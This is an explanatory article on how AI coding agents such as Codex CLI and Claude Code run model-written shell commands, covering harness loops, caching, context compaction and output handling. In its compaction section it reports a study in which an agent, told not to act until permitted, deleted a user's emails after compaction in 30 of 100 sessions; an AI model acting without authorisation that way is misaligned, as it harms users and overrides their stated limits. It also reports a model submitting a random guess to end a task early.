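# What happens when a language model's output is executed in a shell

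## When a model writes a command, what does the acting?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows from it. Developers have recently built programs around these models, such as OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, that run some of this text as commands on a computer and return the results to the model. A person types a request in ordinary English, and over the next few minutes files change, tests run and perhaps a message goes out to another machine.

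The model writes the command, but other software has to run it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of Codex CLI, describes what happens when the program queries a model. Software converts the text of the request into tokens, which are integers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary. The model produces more tokens, and software converts those back into text. None of these steps creates or changes a file. The model produces the characters `mkdir report` in the same way as a line of verse, and the characters alone don't create a directory. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." A model can describe sending an email or writing a file, but other software has to do it.

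That other software is mostly ordinary, and much of it is decades older than language models.

### The programs between the text and the disk

The shell is the central piece. The Open Group (2024), the consortium that publishes the POSIX standard for Unix-like operating systems, defines a shell as a program that interprets sequences of text input as commands. Bash and zsh are common shells. When Bash receives `mkdir report`, it reads the first word as the name of a program, starts that program, and passes it the second word.

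A process is a running program. It has its own memory and its own working directory, which is the folder where the system looks for any file whose path does not begin with a slash. So `mkdir report` can create a folder in different places, depending on the working directory of the process that runs it.

A terminal is the window, or formerly the screen and keyboard, through which a person types commands to a shell and reads the output. People often use "terminal" to mean the shell itself. But a shell can also take commands from a file or another program, with nobody typing, and this is how it receives a model's text.

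A process normally has two outgoing streams of text. Standard output carries its main results, and standard error carries diagnostic messages, such as missing-file errors. When the process ends, it also returns an exit code from 0 to 255 to the process that started it. GNU's *Exit Status*, a page of the Bash manual, explains that zero means success and any other number means failure, so that different numbers can indicate different problems. Bash reports 127 when it cannot find the command. If a signal from the system kills the process, Bash reports 128 plus the signal's number, so signal 9 yields 137.

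A side effect is any change a command makes beyond printing text, such as deleting a file, sending a message, or adding a row to a database. The term is a little misleading, because many commands have no purpose other than their side effects.

When a model writes a command, a separate program called the harness runs it. The harness also provides the shell, sends the model its prompts and returns the results. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026), a survey of the field, uses the word in much this sense and lists enforcing rules about what may run as one of the harness's duties. The model requests a command through a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and gives the details the tool needs. In Codex CLI, the tool for running commands is `shell`, and the details include the command, a working directory and a time limit.

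The observation is the text that the harness returns to the model after the command runs. It may include standard output, standard error and the exit code, or omit some of these. Prompts, tool calls and observations accumulate in the transcript. At each step, the model receives as much of the transcript as fits in the context window (the most tokens the model can take into account in one call). In a purely text-based setup, the model sees the machine only through the transcript. If an observation is wrong, the model cannot check it against the machine without running another command.

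### One command, three arrangements

`mkdir report` is one of the simplest commands with a side effect. It makes a directory, or folder, named `report`. The Open Group's *mkdir* (2024), the command's specification, specifies no use of standard output. The command writes to standard error only if something goes wrong, and its exit code is zero if it created the requested directory. A successful run therefore prints nothing, so the command is a good test of what text can and cannot show.

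Suppose a person asks a chatbot how to make a folder, and the reply contains `mkdir report`. The reply itself doesn't create a directory. If the person pastes the command into a terminal and presses Enter, the directory appears, and the person has done the acting. They chose where and when to run the command, and they had a chance to spot a mistake before running it.

The second arrangement became popular in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release. In a post on the blog Engraved, Jonas Degrave gave a prompt telling the chatbot to act as a Linux terminal and reply only with what the terminal would show. He credited the idea to Frederic Besse. A good imitation answers `mkdir report` with an empty reply or a fresh prompt, as a real shell would. If the user then lists the files, `report` will probably appear. Hackaday's *A VM in an AI* (2022) recounts how Degrave made a file this way, put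 text in it and got a readable file back.

No process had run, though. The file listing was predicted output, a model's guess at what a command would print, and not executed output, which comes from a process that ran. Hyperorg's *Computers inside computers inside computers…* (2022), a blog post from the same week, remarks that under most definitions of "exist" such a file system does not exist anywhere. Hackaday wrote more loosely of access to a complete virtual machine, meaning a whole computer reproduced in software. The software developer Willison (2022) more accurately wrote that Degrave had got ChatGPT to "hallucinate" replies from the internet. Like the first arrangement, the second leaves no directory on disk. `report` is a word in a transcript, and it lasts only as long as that part of the transcript stays in the model's context.

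When a model runs in a harness, it can emit a tool call that contains `mkdir report`. The harness passes the command to a shell, the shell starts a `mkdir` process, and that process makes a system call that creates the directory. The Open Group's *mkdir, mkdirat* (2024) describes the effects of this call. It creates an empty directory with new timestamps and updates the modification time of the folder that contains it. The new directory's owner is the user account under which the process ran, so the owner field doesn't show that a model wrote the command. The directory remains after the conversation ends, even if the harness later drops the exchange from the transcript to save space.

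The harness determines which disk the directory is on. With Anthropic's tool for shell commands, the developer's own application runs the commands, so the directory appears wherever that application runs them. Anthropic also offers a code execution tool that runs on Anthropic's servers, so the directory would appear there.

A real run can also fail. According to The Open Group, the function creates nothing if something named `report` already exists there, if the account lacks permission to write in the folder or if the disk is full. `mkdir` then writes an error message to standard error and returns a non-zero exit code. The exit code is a good but imperfect guide to what happened, so a person or program has to check the disk to find out what is there. If a user asks for several directories at once, The Open Group notes, `mkdir` may create some of them and still report an error. With the option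 `-p`, it returns zero for a directory that already existed, even though it changed nothing.

### From translating commands to running them

Systems that turn English into shell commands existed before ChatGPT, and the early ones mostly wrote commands without running them. *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* (Agarwal, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference from July to November 2020. Each system received an English description of a task and returned up to five Bash commands, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. Twenty teams signed up and nine lasted through the final test phase. The organisers did not run the commands. They compared the text of each one with a reference answer, on a scale from −1 to 1 that rewarded the right program with the right options and ignored file names. A system that offered `touch directory`, which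 makes an empty file, when the answer was `mkdir directory` got −1 times its stated confidence. The winning team scored 0.532, against 0.138 for the baseline, an older system called Tellina. The organisers had considered scoring by execution, but this would have required an isolated Bash environment, and they thought side effects would be hard to measure and compare. For example, in a folder that holds only text files, a command that deletes everything and a command that deletes text files both leave an empty folder. The user still had to run the commands and deal with errors. In the report's sample session, a person tries to unpack an archive into a folder `temp`, gets an error because the folder is missing, types `mkdir temp` and tries again.

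By 2023 a program could do that person's part. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a study from the evaluation group METR, describes four agents made by combining OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude with a scaffolding program, now called a harness. The program ran the models' Bash and Python code in a virtual machine and added each outcome to the prompt. The agents were given twelve tasks, from finding a password on a file system to carrying out a phishing attack, and completed only the easiest. Human overseers reviewed many of the actions with side effects before they ran, and in rare cases blocked one and made up the result, so the results the models saw did not always come from the shell. Commercial products followed, including OpenAI's Codex CLI in April 2025. Bin and colleagues group it with Claude Code, Google's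 Gemini CLI and Aider as systems that run commands, inspect a working folder, read the textual results and use approvals and sandboxes (restricted environments that limit what a command can reach). A single request to such an agent can now lead to hundreds of tool calls, Bolin writes, and its main product is often the code it has changed on the user's machine, while the closing message confirms the work.

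### What counts as a terminal agent

Both the products and the research systems tend to go by the name "agent", which covers a great deal. Bin and colleagues propose something narrower. They reserve "terminal agent" for systems whose work moves forward mainly through commands and their results, and they offer three tests:

- Running commands in a terminal is the main way the work makes progress.
- What comes back (output, errors, logs, exit codes, changes in the state of the machine) materially shapes what the system does next.
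- Taking the terminal away would materially change the core of what the system does.

The tests apply to a particular job, not to a whole product. OpenHands, a platform that gives a model a terminal, a code editor and a browser, passes when it repairs software by running commands and reading the results, but fails on a job that it does mostly in the browser. SWE-agent, a research system that works on software repositories, passes when feedback from commands drives the repair. A program that writes a software patch in one go and never runs it fails, as do an agent that chooses its actions by looking at the screen and a chat assistant that is only started from the command line. A system can pass without a visible terminal window, because the survey tests for the execution of commands and the evidence it returns.

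Words like "main" and "materially" leave room for argument about mixed cases, but the three versions of `mkdir report` are easy enough to classify. The chatbot's suggestion and the imitation terminal don't meet the definition because no command runs. The harness that runs `mkdir report` once and then stops creates a real directory, but it fails the second test because there is no later action for the result to affect. The definition classifies systems by how they get their work done, so a system outside it can still delete a folder.

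## How does the loop around the model work, step by step?

Bolin's January 2026 account of Codex CLI follows one request through the harness. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces the project to new readers. Codex has to call the model more than once, and it runs commands between the calls. Bolin calls everything from the user's message to the closing reply a "turn".

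### From the request to the final message

Codex first builds a request in JSON, a text format for structured data. The request contains general instructions for the model, a list of tools and a list of input items. In Bolin's example the input has five items. The first describes the sandbox and the rules for asking permission. The second and third are optional and hold standing instructions, which Codex collects from configuration files and other sources. The fourth gives the working directory and the user's shell, zsh. The fifth is the request for a diagram, the only item the user typed.

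Each item has a role, which indicates how much weight its content should carry. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. OpenAI's server builds a single prompt from its own system message, the tools, the instructions and the input, in that order.

The tool list defines the `shell` tool with a name, a one-line description and the parameters a call can include, such as `command`, `workdir` and `timeout_ms`. Only `command` is required.

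In Bolin's example, the model's first reply contains a reasoning item, with a readable summary and an encrypted portion, and a function call, which is OpenAI's name for a tool call. The call specifies the `shell` tool, the command `cat README.md` (which prints the file), and the working directory. It also includes an identifier that begins `call_8675309`.

A harness can check a call before running it. *Components of A Coding Agent*, by the machine-learning writer Raschka, lists four checks, which are whether the tool exists, whether the arguments are valid, whether the user has to approve the call, and whether the path is inside the project folder. If the call passes, the harness runs the command. Codex then adds the model's reasoning item and function call to the input, along with a new item of type `function_call_output`. This item contains the text of the README and repeats the call's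 identifier, so that each result can be matched to its call when a reply contains several.

Codex now calls the model again with the longer list. The model may output another command, and the cycle repeats until the model outputs a message with no tool call. Here it ends with a message that it has added a diagram of the client/server architecture. Codex displays the message and waits for the user. When the user replies that the diagram lacks a bike shed, Codex appends the model's message and the user's reply to the list and starts a new turn with the whole earlier conversation in the prompt.

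In pseudocode, the loop is short:

```
input = [permissions, standing instructions, environment, user request]

repeat:
    reply = call_model(instructions, tools, input)
    add every item of reply to input

    if reply contains no tool call:
        show reply to the user
        stop

    for each call in reply:
        result = run(call.command, call.workdir, call.timeout_ms)
        add {call_id: call.call_id, output: result} to input
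```

In this version, only the model's output can end the loop. Other harnesses add a limit. *The Agentic Loop Deep Dive*, a tutorial from Hugging Face, which hosts many open AI models, presents a small harness that stops when the model calls the function `final_answer()` or after 50 steps. Limits matter because some runs repeat the same command without making progress.

A model can end its turn before the work is complete. In its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4o, METR gave the model a tool for submitting answers, and using it ended the run. One task was to find the word that produced a SHA-256 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. The agent tried a single search script and then submitted "fence", a random guess. METR examined 152 failed runs and judged that the decisive mistake in 18 of them was submitting an answer too early.

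The identifier on a result is similarly limited, because it links the result to a request but a harness can attach it to any text. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), which examines the source code of 13 coding agents, describes an unusual case in Agentless, a system for repairing software. When Agentless uses Anthropic's models, the model calls an editing tool and always receives the hard-coded reply "File is successfully edited". Agentless uses the tool-call format to get structured output from the model, then collects the requested edits and applies them later.

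### When the harness has to find the command in the text

Earlier systems had no separate item for a tool call. The best-known pattern comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which used Google's language model PaLM. The prompt contained a few solved examples written as alternating thoughts, actions and observations, and the model continued in the same style. For questions about facts, the model had three actions. `search[...]` returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, `lookup[...]` returned the next sentence that contained a given phrase, and `finish[...]` gave the answer and ended the run. Thoughts stayed in the transcript and had no effect outside it.

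With this format, the model judged factual claims correctly 60.9% of the time, compared with 56.3% when it reasoned without looking anything up. On questions that required several Wikipedia pages, it scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for reasoning alone. Agents still use the cycle without the original format. Rombaut found that seven of the 13 agents, including Codex CLI, use a ReAct loop as their main control structure.

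Command tags are a more compact text format. In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 3,255 automatically generated terminal tasks. Their models make a directory by writing `<command>mkdir report</command>`, optionally after some reasoning. The harness runs the text between the tags, then adds a user message to the conversation with the command's output and whether it succeeded. The episode ends when the model writes `<command>done</command>` or, during training, after 16 turns.

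Text formats like these work with almost any model, but they require more interpretation by the harness, which has to distinguish a command the model is issuing from one it only mentions. A model can also keep writing after its command and make up the output, so a prediction appears where the real result should be. In the systems from Gandhi and colleagues and from Hugging Face, results come back under the user role, the same role as the person's requests. Codex's separate item types remove some of this ambiguity.

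Function calls still have to be parsed. In Bolin's example, the arguments arrive as a string of JSON, which the harness has to decode before it can run anything. METR recorded a GPT-4o run in which the model began a Bash call, broke off in the middle of a line of code and filled the rest with whitespace. That ended the run. METR considered the failure easy to fix with better error handling.

Rombaut's survey describes several ways to handle unreadable output. The minimal agent mini-swe-agent raises a `FormatError` and adds the error message to the history, so the model can read it at the next call. SWE-agent has ten parsers for models that format their output differently. AutoCodeRover lets the model describe a search in plain language, and a second model call converts the description into JSON, with up to five retries. The first approach wastes a step, the second adds code to maintain, and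 the third requires an extra model call.

Hugging Face's harness turns errors of every kind into observations. The model writes Python, and if the code fails, the harness adds the name of the error to the history as the next message. It does the same when it refuses a command. The harness permits only eight shell commands, and `mkdir` isn't one of them, so if the model tries to create the `report` directory, no `mkdir` process starts and the model gets back "Error: PermissionError: Command mkdir not allowed". The model reads this message on the next call and can try something else.

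### What the model remembers

The model keeps no memory between calls. When Codex makes the second call in the README example, the model has the file's contents only because the harness put them in the prompt. Bolin describes the requests as fully stateless, meaning the server needs no stored record of earlier ones. OpenAI offers an option that refers back to a previous response, but Codex did not use it in January 2026, partly for simplicity and partly because some customers forbid OpenAI to store their data.

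Several products advertise a memory that lasts between sessions, which is also mostly stored text. Gemini CLI, for example, has a tool that appends notes to a file called `GEMINI.md`, and the harness loads that file into later prompts.

Rereading everything gets expensive. Suppose that each of 100 steps adds 2,000 tokens and that the harness resends the whole transcript every time. The first call sends 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the hundredth 200,000. The total is

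2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10,100,000 tokens.

That is about 50 times the length of the final transcript. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the tokens sent, so the total for 200 steps would be 40.2 million.

The assumptions are close to ordinary use. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 357,000 model calls from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. When the context grew from one call to the next, it grew by an average of 1,719 tokens in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex. A session of a hundred steps is long but not rare. The median session had 15 calls that followed a tool result, and a tenth of sessions had 135 or more. Across all calls, the models took in 54.9 billion tokens and produced 187 million, a ratio of nearly 300 to one. The researchers recorded their own group's use, so patterns may differ in other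 kinds of work.

The harness no longer has to send all of this over the network. The trade publication InfoQ reports that in February 2026 OpenAI introduced a mode based on WebSocket, a connection that stays open between messages, in which the server keeps the conversation history in memory. According to OpenAI's developer documentation (*WebSocket mode*), the client then sends only the new items and a reference to the previous response. The mode also works for customers who forbid data storage. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) says OpenAI introduced the mode because one bug fix can take dozens of requests, and the delays add up to minutes. *WebSocket Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a personal blog, says that Codex CLI soon made this its default connection and that work with many tool calls ran up to 40% faster. The mode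 reduces transmission and waiting time, but the model still needs the accumulated conversation as input at every step.

### Prompt caching

Providers make rereading cheaper and faster by storing some of the computation. For each token in a prompt, a model computes intermediate results that depend on the tokens before it. If the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, the provider can reuse those results and process only what is new. *Silent and Costly* (2026) puts the price of cached input at roughly a tenth of the normal rate and the reduction in delay at up to 80%. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested caching over 500 agent sessions with four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found significant savings for all four.

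In the 100-step example, the provider bills 200,000 new tokens at the full rate and the other 9.9 million at a tenth of it. The input then costs as much as 1.19 million uncached tokens would, leaving aside any charge for writing to the cache. Bolin writes that with cache hits the cost of running the model grows linearly rather than quadratically. That is a fair description of the fresh computation but not of the bill, because the provider charges for every cached token on every call. Zhu and colleagues found that 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache, and that these tokens still made up 59.5% of the total cost at list prices.

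Caching also affects how a harness updates its transcript. Reuse stops at the first difference, so an edit near the beginning forces the provider to process everything after it again. Codex once listed some tools in an inconsistent order, and this alone caused cache misses. If the user changes the working directory during a conversation, Codex leaves the entry for the old directory in place and appends a new one. The transcript then contains both directories, and the model has to use the later one.

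Some cache misses happen even when the earlier text is unchanged, because providers discard cached results after a while and people often take longer than that to read an answer and type the next request. Zhu and colleagues found that most misses came after these pauses. Over the whole collection, cache misses led to 3.8 times as much fresh processing as new text did.

### Compaction and what it can lose

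Caching makes a long transcript cheaper but not shorter, and the context window has to hold both the model's input and its output. The simplest harnesses do nothing to prevent the window from overflowing. Rombaut notes that mini-swe-agent crashes when this happens. METR's harness removed the middle of the transcript and always kept the task instructions, the first few actions and the most recent ones.

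Many products use compaction, which replaces the transcript with a shorter version. In an early version of Codex, the user typed `/compact` and the model wrote a summary that became the new input. Codex now compacts automatically when the conversation passes a set number of tokens. OpenAI's server returns a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one that is meant to preserve the model's understanding of the conversation. Users can't read that item to check what it contains.

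Of the sessions Zhu and colleagues collected, 9.7% had at least one compaction. The rate was 18.4% for Codex and 4.5% for Claude Code, a difference the researchers attribute to Codex's shorter context. Most compactions (86.5%) came mid-turn, after a tool result, so there was no new user message that might have restated the instructions.

A compactor has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the next steps will require. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the losses also accumulate, because the harness carries the shortened version forward and the next compaction starts from it. If the summary omits a file's contents, the model can easily recover them by requesting `cat` again, but a restriction that the user typed once may exist only in the transcript.

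In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete from an inbox, and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

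The summary had kept the restriction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 and in 28 of the other 75, so omitting the restriction seems to account for most of the deletions. It doesn't account for all of them, because the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when the researchers repeated the restriction in the first message after compaction.

The same researchers inserted restrictions and preferences into long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions, and checked whether they survived compaction. On average, 17% did. Far more survived in short contexts, with around 90% surviving in tool-using sessions when the context was 10,000 tokens long. Results also varied widely between systems, and GPT-5.4-mini kept from 6.7% to 98% depending on the kind of session. Most of the compactors were open-weight models with prompts taken from existing products,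 so the average is weak evidence about the encrypted method that Codex now uses.

There are partial remedies. Gemini CLI follows each summary with another model call that checks for missing information. Wang and colleagues had a separate program extract the user's restrictions and append them to every summary, which raised the restrictions' survival rate above 90%. Raschka recommends keeping the full transcript on disk alongside the shortened one. A person can then look up what the user originally asked for, but the model doesn't receive it unless the harness puts it back into the prompt.

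## How does a command reach a real terminal, and what comes back?

A single line in the loop's pseudocode runs the command and collects the result. Developers have built that step in three main ways. The harness can start a new process for each command, send every command to one shell that stays open, or type keystrokes into a pseudo-terminal and read back the screen. A pseudo-terminal is software that stands in for a keyboard and display, so a program can operate a shell as a person would. The choice of method affects where later commands run, which programs the model can use and how much of the result it can read.

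The command `cd /tmp` changes the working directory to `/tmp`, a folder for temporary files, and `pwd` prints the name of the working directory. A person who types `cd /tmp` and then `pwd` sees `/tmp`.

### The same two commands, relayed three ways

The agent mini-swe-agent starts a new process for each command. According to its project page, *The minimal AI software engineering agent*, it uses `subprocess.run`, a Python function that starts a program, waits for it to end and returns the result. When the model requests `cd /tmp`, a new shell starts, changes its own working directory and exits, so the change is lost. The next request starts another shell in the original folder, so `pwd` prints something like `/home/user/project` instead of `/tmp`, even though both commands succeeded.

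mini-SWE-agent's *FAQ* lists this as a limitation. The agent can't change directories from one command to the next, and it can't export environment variables, which are named settings that a shell passes to the programs it starts. The remedy is to put everything in one command. `cd /tmp && pwd` prints `/tmp`, and the developers report that some models, including Claude, add such a prefix without instructions to do so. Files last in any case, because they are on the disk. If the model requests `cd /tmp` and then `mkdir report`, the new directory survives, but it is in the project folder and not in `/tmp`.

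Claude Code also runs each command in a separate process, but it carries the working directory over to the next one. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, this works only inside the project folder and any other folders the user has added. `/tmp` is normally outside these folders, so after `cd /tmp` Claude Code returns to the project folder and adds the notice "Shell cwd was reset to", followed by the folder's name, to the command's result. If the model then runs `pwd`, it gets the project folder, as it would in mini-swe-agent, but here the notice has already warned it. Environment variables don't carry over by default.

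Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide to the shell tool that developers can add to their applications, describes a persistent shell, which is one bash process that the application keeps running between tool calls. The application writes commands into a pipe, a one-way channel between processes, and reads the output from another. `cd /tmp` returns no text, but if the next command is `pwd`, it returns `/tmp`. Every later command starts in `/tmp` too, and environment variables also last until the application restarts the shell.

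The makers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, use keystrokes. Terminal-Bench's *Terminus* (2025) describes an agent whose only tool is a session in tmux, a program that keeps a terminal session open and lets other programs type into it and copy its screen. The agent's own code runs outside the container that holds the task, so it still works when the software inside is broken. After the two commands, the screen would look roughly like this:

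```
user@box:~$ cd /tmp
user@box:/tmp$ pwd
/tmp
user@box:/tmp$
```

The answer is the same as the persistent shell's, but the terminal also returns the shell's prompts and a copy of the typed commands, so the model has to find the answer among them.

A typed command also needs an Enter keypress to run. *Terminal-World* (2026) reproduces the prompt for the successor agent, Terminus 2, in which the model writes each action as `keystrokes` and a `duration` to wait. According to the prompt, a command won't execute unless it ends with `\n`, the code for a new line. If the model left it out after `cd /tmp`, the text would stay on the command line, and the next keystrokes, `pwd\n`, would continue the same command. The shell would then try to run `cd /tmppwd` and report that no such directory exists.

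Even correct keystrokes can be misinterpreted or arrive out of order. *PrimeAgentOrchestrator* (2026), a tool that starts coding agents in terminal windows, pastes text into tmux instead of using tmux's standard typing command, because tmux can interpret characters such as `#` and `;` as its own syntax. The tool waits until the text appears on the screen before it presses Enter. In the Mac's Terminal application, it waits half a second so that Enter doesn't arrive before the pasted text.

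### Programs that wait for an answer

Some programs stop and wait for input. `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, prompts for a password, and `vim`, a text editor, fills the screen and waits for keystrokes.

A fresh process usually has nobody to answer its prompts. If the harness has closed the input, a program that prompts for input reaches the end of the input and normally quits. If the input is open but nothing arrives, the program waits until something stops it. `sudo` normally reads the password from a terminal and exits with an error if there isn't one.

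The persistent shell in Anthropic's guide has the same difficulty. Anthropic says the session can't run `vim`, the page viewer `less`, password prompts or any other command that waits for input. The sample code makes the problem slightly worse because it sends each command down the same pipe as a second line, which prints an end marker. A program that reads from this pipe can take the second line as its input. The shell then never runs that line, so the marker never appears and the session hangs.

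A model that types into a pseudo-terminal can respond to interactive programs. Terminal-Bench notes that Terminus can edit a file in vim or emacs and move through a menu with the arrow keys. It could also type a password at a prompt. The password would be hidden on the screen, but it would appear in the transcript as part of the model's output. The model also has to keep track of which program is receiving its keystrokes. If vim is in insert mode, typing `pwd` and pressing Enter adds a line to the document instead of running the command.

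A pseudo-terminal alone isn't enough for this kind of exchange, because the harness has to support it too. Gandhi and colleagues keep a persistent shell on a pseudo-terminal, but their models send one complete command per turn and are told to use non-interactive options. The models can't use vim or `htop`, a live display of running processes. A harness can also answer routine questions in advance. The one in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) automatically confirms prompts from package managers, which install software.

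### How the harness knows that a command has finished

If each command runs in a fresh process, the operating system reports when the process ends and supplies its exit code, which is one of the method's main advantages.

A persistent shell keeps running after a command finishes, so the application can't tell from the pipe alone when the command's output is complete. Anthropic's sample code therefore has the shell `echo` an end marker after each command, a unique string that begins with `__CLAUDE_BASH_DONE_`. The application reads line by line until it finds the marker, then returns everything before it.

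Mini-SWE-agent reports that its developers tried persistent shells in earlier work and gave them up. They tried watching process numbers and waiting for the shell's prompt to return, but found all of these heuristics unreliable. A bad command could kill the shell, and interrupting a command could spoil the output of later ones.

In Terminus, the model chooses how long to wait after sending a command, and the harness then copies whatever is on the screen without detecting whether the command has finished. The Terminus-style prompt in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) suggests waiting 0.1 seconds for a command like `cd` and one second for a compiler, and tells the model never to wait longer than 60 seconds. If the command is still running, the model sends empty keystrokes and a new waiting time. A five-minute build therefore needs at least five waits. If the model types the next command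 too early, the running program may read the keystrokes as input, or they may stay unread until the shell is free.

Most harnesses also set a time limit, because some commands never end. The limit in Anthropic's sample code is 30 seconds. If a command runs longer, the application kills the shell and everything it started, then opens a new shell. The model receives an error that the command didn't finish in time, but it isn't told that the working directory and environment variables have been lost. If this happened between `cd /tmp` and `pwd`, `pwd` would print the application's starting folder. The sample code also discards any output the command had produced. The harness that Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) built for *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* returns that partial output when it can.

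A single time limit works badly for some commands. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* uses two: 60 seconds without activity and 600 seconds in total. A build that keeps printing output can run for ten minutes, but a calculation that prints nothing times out after one.

A timeout also doesn't show whether the command took effect. It may have sent a message or added a row to a database just before the limit. *Nexus* (2026), a paper from Nexilume Research, tested the related case of a worker process that dies partway through a task. The restarted task repeated six additions to stored data when there was no record of completed operations, and none when there was. Keeping the record added an average of 0.933 seconds in normal runs. If a crash comes after an operation takes effect but before it is recorded, the restarted task can still repeat it, and the system that receives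 the data has to detect the duplicate.

### Background processes

A web server is supposed to keep running, so a harness that waits for it to finish will wait forever. A shell can start such a program in the background, usually with `&` at the end of the line, and go on to the next command.

Running a server in the background doesn't always let the harness continue, because the background process inherits the shell's output pipe. If the harness reads until that pipe closes, as `subprocess.run` does when it captures output, it can keep waiting after the shell has exited. Sending the server's output to a file avoids this.

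Claude Code has an option to run a command in the background, and it also moves a command there when the time limit passes. The limit is two minutes by default, and the model can request up to ten. After a command is moved at the limit, the model receives a notice that it didn't complete, the name of the file collecting its output, and a note that any `cd` inside the command had no effect on the session. According to Anthropic, Claude Code instead stops some commands at the limit, such as those that start with `sleep` or run the version-control program git.

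The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* tries to recognise servers before they start. It compares each command with 16 patterns for common web frameworks and runs any match in the background on a pseudo-terminal, while ordinary commands use pipes. The pseudo-terminal also prevents delays in output, because many programs send output to a terminal line by line but collect it into larger blocks before sending it to a pipe. A server on a pipe may therefore appear silent for a long time, and if the harness kills it, the unsent text is lost.

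Processes can also outlive their shell. Anthropic's guide describes a restarted session as having no running processes, but the sample code kills only the shell when the model requests a restart. On Linux, a background server started by the shell can survive and keep occupying its network port. If it does, the next attempt to start the server will fail for no visible reason.

### What goes missing on the way back

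Commands can print far more than a model can usefully read, so harnesses cut the output. They differ in which part they keep.

| Harness | What the model gets when the output is long |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's sample code for the bash tool | The first 100 lines and a count of the total |
| Claude Code, successful command | All of it up to about 30,000 characters; beyond that, a short preview from the start and the path of a file with the rest |
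| Claude Code, failed command | About 10,000 characters from the beginning and the end, with no file |
| Gupta and colleagues | The beginning and the end |

If a test run prints 5,000 lines, with an error message in the middle and a summary at the end, the first 100 lines contain neither. Cutting the middle keeps the summary, which is why Gupta and colleagues chose it, but it may remove the message that explains the failure. Claude Code's file lets the model search for the missing part, but only if Claude Code counts the command as successful. A nonzero exit code usually means failure, but Claude Code makes an exception for programs such as `grep`, a text search that returns 1 when it finds no match.

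Terminus is also limited by the size of the screen. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) reproduces the original version's prompt, which separates the "Current Terminal Screen", containing only the visible part, from "New Terminal History". A model that receives only the screen gets just the end of a long output and has to scroll or repeat the command to get the rest.

Standard output and standard error may also arrive as one text, just as a terminal normally displays them together. Anthropic's sample merges them so that each error message appears where it occurred. The model can then follow the order of events but can't always tell which lines were results and which were diagnostics. Gupta and colleagues return output and error text separately, which labels the errors but can lose their position among the other lines.

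Some characters in a command's output control the display. These include colour codes and the carriage return, which moves the cursor back to the start of the line so that a progress bar can redraw itself. If the output goes through a pipe, a hundred redraws can arrive as a hundred pieces of text, although many programs turn off their progress bars when they detect a pipe. A copy of the screen shows only the bar's last state.

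Exit codes are easy to lose. A terminal screen doesn't normally display them, so a model in Terminus has to type `echo $?` to see the last command's exit code. Anthropic's sample code doesn't collect them, so if `mkdir report` fails because the directory already exists, the model receives the error message as ordinary text and has to infer from the wording that the command failed. Gandhi and colleagues collect the exit code from their pseudo-terminal, so a harness can use a terminal and still record exit codes. Even then, the exit code may belong to the wrong program. If the model pipes test output through `tail` to shorten it, bash by default reports the exit code of `tail`, which is zero even when the tests fail.

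Sometimes the harness removes text by accident. `printf hello` prints `hello` without starting a new line, so in Anthropic's sample, the end marker lands on the same line. The code discards that whole line when it finds the marker, and the model gets an empty result. The same happens to the last line of any file that doesn't end with a newline. Other results are accurate but omit the cause. When a user caps the memory available to Claude Code's commands and they exceed it, the operating system kills a command, but the result doesn't include any information about the cap.

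### The missing newline

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) shows the effect of a small mismatch between model and relay. It contains 40 capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which the player must retrieve a hidden piece of data. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were given two ways to use a machine. In one, the harness ran each command separately. In the other, the model typed into a pseudo-terminal, with instructions in the prompt to end each command with a newline.

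In one attempt at an exercise called Urgent, GPT-4o ended every command with a newline and unpacked the supplied archive. In another attempt, it wrote `unzip forensics_urgent.zip` without a newline. The text reached the terminal but didn't run, because the newline does the job of pressing Enter. The harness then returned a message that it had received no output for 30 seconds, and GPT-4o concluded that there was a serious problem with the terminal or its environment. It used eight more of its 15 allowed steps before it added a newline, and it soon began leaving the newline out again. The prompt contained only the last three exchanges, which may be part of the reason.

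The message was true, but it would have been the same whether the command had never been submitted or was running without printing anything. A copy of the screen, with `unzip forensics_urgent.zip` still on the command line, might have made the mistake easier to find.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently included the newline and used the terminal well. On the hardest exercise, it started a network scan, saw after two steps that the scan was making little progress, and stopped it with Ctrl+C. When the agent ran separate commands instead, it had failed even to connect to that exercise's server.

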